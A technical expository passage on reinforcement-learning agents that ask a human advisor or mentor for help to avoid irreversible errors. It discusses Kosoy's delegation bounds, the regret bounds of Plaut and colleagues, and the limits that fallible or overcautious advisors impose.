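Delegations are also limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when hypotheses with a probability of at least η disagree with its plan about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice reduces its uncertainty by an expected amount of at least the order of ηε. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of

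ln N / (ηε).

Halving ε doubles this number. An advisor who rarely takes the best action is still sane, but the agent may have to ask more often.

If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(−3/4). Its share of the largest possible total reward is then at most the same constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). This bound is 0.1 times the constant for a horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.01 times the constant for 100 million steps. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

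The constant can be very large because it grows as N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, N^(3/2) is 1,000, so even if everything else in the constant equalled 1, the bound would be uninformative for horizons shorter than about 10¹² steps. The designer also has to choose η and T for a particular γ, which must be high enough that Blackwell-optimal actions are optimal under every hypothesis.

An agent that always delegates would not meet this bound. In Kosoy's example, the agent faces a row of slot machines with different average payouts. No choice of machine is ruinous, so an advisor who picks at random counts as sane. But an agent that keeps deferring to this advisor loses a fixed share of the reward forever.

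### Asking a mentor when no state repeats

A finite list of hypotheses rarely fits a robot with cameras, which may never see exactly the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and assume the agent has no prior knowledge of how the environment works. On any step the agent can ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current state.

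The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m that always takes the same action in the same state. This policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn, meaning that some prediction method makes at most d mistakes on any sequence of states. The class of policies that cross the ledge whenever the wind speed is below an unknown threshold doesn't meet this condition, because an adversarial environment could keep producing winds close to the threshold. For such policies, the theorem requires some randomness in the states, so that the environment can't keep producing a few difficult cases.

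The agent also has to transfer knowledge between similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: for all states s and s′,

distance between P(· | s, π^m(s)) and P(· | s, π^m(s′)) ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

The left side compares the effects in s of the action the mentor takes there and the action the mentor would take in s′. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. If s and s′ are close, the two actions must have nearly the same effects in s.

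This condition is hard to meet wherever the mentor switches from one action to another. Suppose the mentor crosses the ledge in winds up to 5 metres per second and goes round in stronger winds. At 5.1, borrowing the action from 4.9 puts the robot on the ledge instead of the long route, so the distance on the left is 1, its maximum. If wind speed is the only coordinate, the two states are 0.2 apart and L must be at least 5. The required L grows without limit as the two winds approach the threshold. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar worry about X-rays, where cancer risk might jump once a spot exceeds 3 millimetres. They argue that a good description of the situation would place cases on either side of the jump far apart. The agent doesn't need to construct this description or know L, but it needs an accurate measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones. They compare this to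 a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

The proof builds the learner in three stages:

1. A standard algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions. To save queries, the agent asks with probability k/T on each of the T steps and trains only on those answers. If the algorithm makes at most R mistakes in k fully supervised steps, the agent makes at most RT/k in T steps on average.
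2. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a state within distance δ where it previously asked because the situation was unfamiliar, and where the mentor took the predicted action. If there isn't one, it asks again. A wrong prediction that passes this check adds at most Lδ to the risk of an irreparable error.
3. Without any change to the algorithm, its regret in the full decision problem is at most about T times the total added risk.

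For example, if n = 1 and T = 10,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the proof sets k = T^(3/4) = 1,000 and δ = T^(−1/2) = 0.01. The agent then makes about 10 wrong predictions, which add about 0.1 to the total risk, and its regret is about 1,000 out of a possible 10,000.

In general, both regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the average number of queries per step both tend to zero. But they fall very slowly when a state has many coordinates, because the agent has to ask for help throughout an n-dimensional space.

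| Coordinates per state, n | Growth of regret and queries | Increase in T that halves the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 16 times |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 64 times |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 4,096 times |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | About 4.2 million times |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that recorded examples could replace many of the queries.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

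The second stage is *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent maximises the product of these payoffs. The total risk over all T steps therefore has to tend to zero as T grows, not just the average risk per step. If the risk per step is 1/√T, the average tends to zero, but at T = 10,000 the risk is 1 per cent per step and survival is practically impossible. The paper's algorithm makes the total risk tend to zero relative to the mentor.

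The same paper shows why the mentor's policy must come from a learnable class. Without that restriction, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids one.

The later paper extends the analysis to reward. Avoiding catastrophe doesn't normally ensure a high return, since a robot can avoid falling by never moving. The third stage works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore choose payoffs that measure how much the agent's next states differ from those the mentor's action would have produced. An agent that keeps this difference small visits nearly the same states as the mentor would, and so earns nearly the same reward.

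Regret here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and goes its own way. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided is therefore charged for every step it spends there. But the standard is the mentor, not V∗:

V∗ − V^π = (V∗ − V^mentor) + (V^mentor − V^π).

The theorem bounds only the second bracket. If the mentor always waits, an agent that always waits has zero regret. The agent doesn't use its observed rewards, so it cannot discover that going round would be better. To make a claim about the true optimum, we must also assume that the mentor is optimal or nearly optimal.

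| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the helper | Avoids ruin and sometimes acts optimally | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class |
| Standard of comparison | The true optimum | The mentor |
| Environment | Finite, and on a known list | Infinitely many states, with transfer between similar ones |
| Can the agent learn to outperform the helper? | Yes | Not by this method |

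### Advisors who sometimes make mistakes

Kosoy concedes that it is unrealistic to assume a human advisor never makes a ruinous choice, and that this assumption excludes the use of AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent by themselves.

Even rare lapses by the advisor matter, because the agent may repeat an action far more often than the advisor does. Suppose the advisor crosses the ledge on one delivery in 1,000 and falls on one crossing in ten, which amounts to one fall per 10,000 deliveries. An agent that counts the ledge as permitted could cross on every delivery while it follows a hypothesis under which the ledge is harmless. It would then fall on one delivery in ten.

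A designer can limit the damage by capping how often the agent takes each action, relative to how often the advisor takes it. If the cap is ten times the advisor's rate, the agent crosses on at most one delivery in 100 and falls on at most one in 1,000. But the cap applies to good actions too. If the advisor goes round only one time in 20, the agent can do so at most half the time, and it loses much of the reward. A tighter cap reduces the risk but also limits how much the agent can improve on the advisor.

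### Advisors who inherit an unfamiliar situation

An advisor that behaves sanely when working alone may also behave badly when working with the agent. The definition of sanity covers every state, including states that only the agent's plans would create. If the advisor takes a certain kind of step one time in 20, it would take ten in a row on its own about once in 10 trillion attempts, but the agent can take all ten deliberately. For example, the agent might replace half the valves in a chemical plant and then hand over control, and an operator following normal procedure could open the wrong line.

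One answer is for the agent to keep written notes on its plan, and for the advisor to do the same when in control. The notes become part of the state. If the advisor would never start replacing valves without a written explanation, then neither would the agent, and the advisor can read the explanation before taking over. The notes help when the advisor lacks only context. If the plan is too complicated for the advisor to judge even with the notes, the original objection still applies.

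### When caution rules out the best action

A sane advisor has to be willing to take an optimal action, but a cautious advisor may not be. Suppose the building has a new lift that delivers a parcel safely in one step, but the advisor distrusts it and never uses it. Using the lift would earn an average reward of 10 per step, while the long route earns 5. If a shield is based on the advisor's habits, the agent loses half the reward it could earn for as long as it follows those habits.

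The theorem no longer applies to this advisor, but one could aim for a weaker guarantee that compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the advisor might take. The robot can have small regret by this measure and still earn only half of what it could. If the advisor is always willing to take some action with a gap of at most δ, the earlier bound limits the loss from this restriction to δ/(1 − γ), or δ per step. For the lift, δ is too large for this bound to be useful.

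The objection is weaker when the advisor would accept each step of a plan but would never have thought of the plan. Every action then passes the check, so the agent can combine the steps in ways the advisor never did. How often this happens depends partly on what counts as an action. An advisor who refuses to "use the lift" might still press each button, but only if they are willing to press it in the state where doing so starts the lift.

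Adding a second advisor can help more directly. If neither advisor ever takes a ruinous action and at least one might take an optimal action in each state, the designer can toss a coin at each delegation to decide who acts. The pair then counts as one ε/2-sane advisor. An advisor who uses the lift would remove the loss caused by one who doesn't, but only if both always avoid ruinous actions.

Plaut and colleagues also suggest that an agent might learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not fatal. Someone who recovers from severe food poisoning, for example, may handle food more carefully afterwards. Their model doesn't cover this kind of learning, which would need a separate assumption that ruinous actions resemble actions whose harm the agent can survive. In the environments with actions a and b, the agent gets no warning before it enters the trap.
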